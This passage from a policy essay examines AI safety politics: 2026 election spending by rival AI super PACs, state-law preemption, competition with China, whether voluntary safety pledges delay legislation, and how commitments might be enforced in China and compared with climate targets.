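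The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. A company can sincerely want regulation and also benefit if it costs rivals more, so a single donor may have both the moral motive of the "Baptists" and the commercial motive of the "bootleggers" in the traditional alliance for regulation. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reports that both sides also spent on state races.

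Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what its opponents spent, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted it.

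In the general election, the networks mostly avoided close races. The industry's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost. Democrats won back Congress that night, so those candidates might have lost even without any AI money. Altman had said in October that the spending was clearly not working.

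The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state votes. People who oppose a data centre may be worried about electricity bills, water or jobs, and few are likely to have read a safety framework. Still, they give politicians a reason to look tough on the industry. Campaigners for safety commitments have to persuade these voters that a missing risk assessment is part of what they already object to.

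### One national rulebook, and the race with China

Opponents of state AI laws reasonably object that the strictest state can in effect make policy for the whole country, since a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. People in other states never voted for the legislators who made that policy. Fifty different reporting rules would also burden a small company more than Google.

But supporters of a single rulebook have often tried to remove state rules before Congress has agreed on a replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. The administration then turned to executive action. President Donald Trump issued an order against state laws that December, and the Federal Communications Commission also explored using its own powers to override them. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected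 to the commission's inquiry, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). If these efforts succeed, California and New York may lose the laws that now do the most to turn companies' promises into legal duties.

Trump has encouraged developers to police themselves, partly to keep the United States ahead of China, though he has shown some openness to more guardrails. Competition with China is a strong argument against rules that would slow development. If American companies wait six months for safety tests while Chinese ones do not, the most advanced systems may end up in a country where courts and newspapers cannot check the government. A domestic group that forced American companies to comply would then have made the world more dangerous by its own standards.

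Competition with China is a stronger objection to commitments that are harder to keep. Publishing four risk tiers takes little time, so competition is a poor excuse for leaving them out. It is a much better objection to the freeze that the four nonprofits want. Some chief executives have supported slowing down, and in September 2026 Altman asked for government help negotiating a slowdown treaty with China. Under a reciprocal treaty, Americans who fear Chinese AI would want their own government to comply, because a US breach could give China a reason to leave.

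### Do voluntary pledges delay laws?

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and called for real regulation. A pledge can make a problem look solved. Politicians can point to a signing ceremony, and companies can say that a law is unnecessary because they already do what it would require. Wang and colleagues warn that a promise can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

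Pledges can also help lead to a law, as the Seoul commitments may have done in California. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulations on the same issues took effect. The British letter would also have had less force without a written pledge to quote.

The British delay does not settle whether pledges delay legislation. The government had pledges to rely on, but it reportedly postponed its law to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. Nobody can observe whether Britain would have legislated sooner without the Seoul summit. The danger of delay is probably greatest when a pledge has no end date and nobody has to report on it, because there is then no obvious moment to declare that it has failed.

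### What could play this part in China

China has few of the groups in the table. Voters cannot remove the government, the Communist Party supervises the courts, and an organisation that publicly accused the leadership of breaking an international commitment would risk closure. Domestic enforcement is therefore more plausible against Chinese companies than against the state.

The Chinese state already has tools for this. Rules from 2023 require providers of many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and they let users complain to the authorities. The assessments focus heavily on political content, so a model that passes may still help someone build a weapon. Prosecutors can sue in the public interest over pollution and misuse of personal data, and the government could give them similar powers over dangerous AI. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments,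 and 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024, so officials have written commitments to hold them to.

There is some evidence from pollution control that ordinary people can help with enforcement. In a nationwide experiment in China, Mark Buntaine and colleagues had volunteers report factories that broke emission limits. Public appeals to regulators on social media reduced violations substantially, while private complaints reduced them less. The volunteers had official data from monitors on the factories' chimneys and drains, and the central government wanted local officials to enforce the limits. Neither condition clearly holds for frontier AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, can compare what Chinese developers publish, but it cannot inspect their laboratories.

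If Chinese leaders decided to break a promise to the United States, probably only people inside the system could object, such as scientific advisers or officials who would have to deal with an accident. Outsiders would seldom hear about it. American negotiators therefore have more reason to ask for verification than with a government its own citizens can sue.

### Harder than climate, with some advantages

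Campaigners can track their country's progress on a climate target because official statistics on fuel use show roughly what it emits, but an AI developer can break a safety promise during a test that no outsider knows about. In both cases, the benefits of compliance are spread across everyone, including people not yet born, but scientists can predict the effects of a tonne of carbon dioxide far better than those of a skipped evaluation.

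Courts also lack a numerical safety standard to apply. European and Californian laws apply to developers whose models were trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but these thresholds don't specify how safe a model must be.

On the other hand, very few companies build frontier models, so the four nonprofits could name most of the leading American developers in one lawsuit, while a climate campaigner faces millions of emitters. AI is also prominent in elections, and victims of the 2026 break-ins can testify about harm that has already happened.

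Because of this concentration, most countries have no developer. A Chilean can demand that Chile cut its emissions, but no campaign in Chile can reach the head office of OpenAI or Zhipu. Chile's government could bar unsafe models from its market. The European Union can credibly threaten this because developers want its customers, but a small country would probably have to join with others to do the same.
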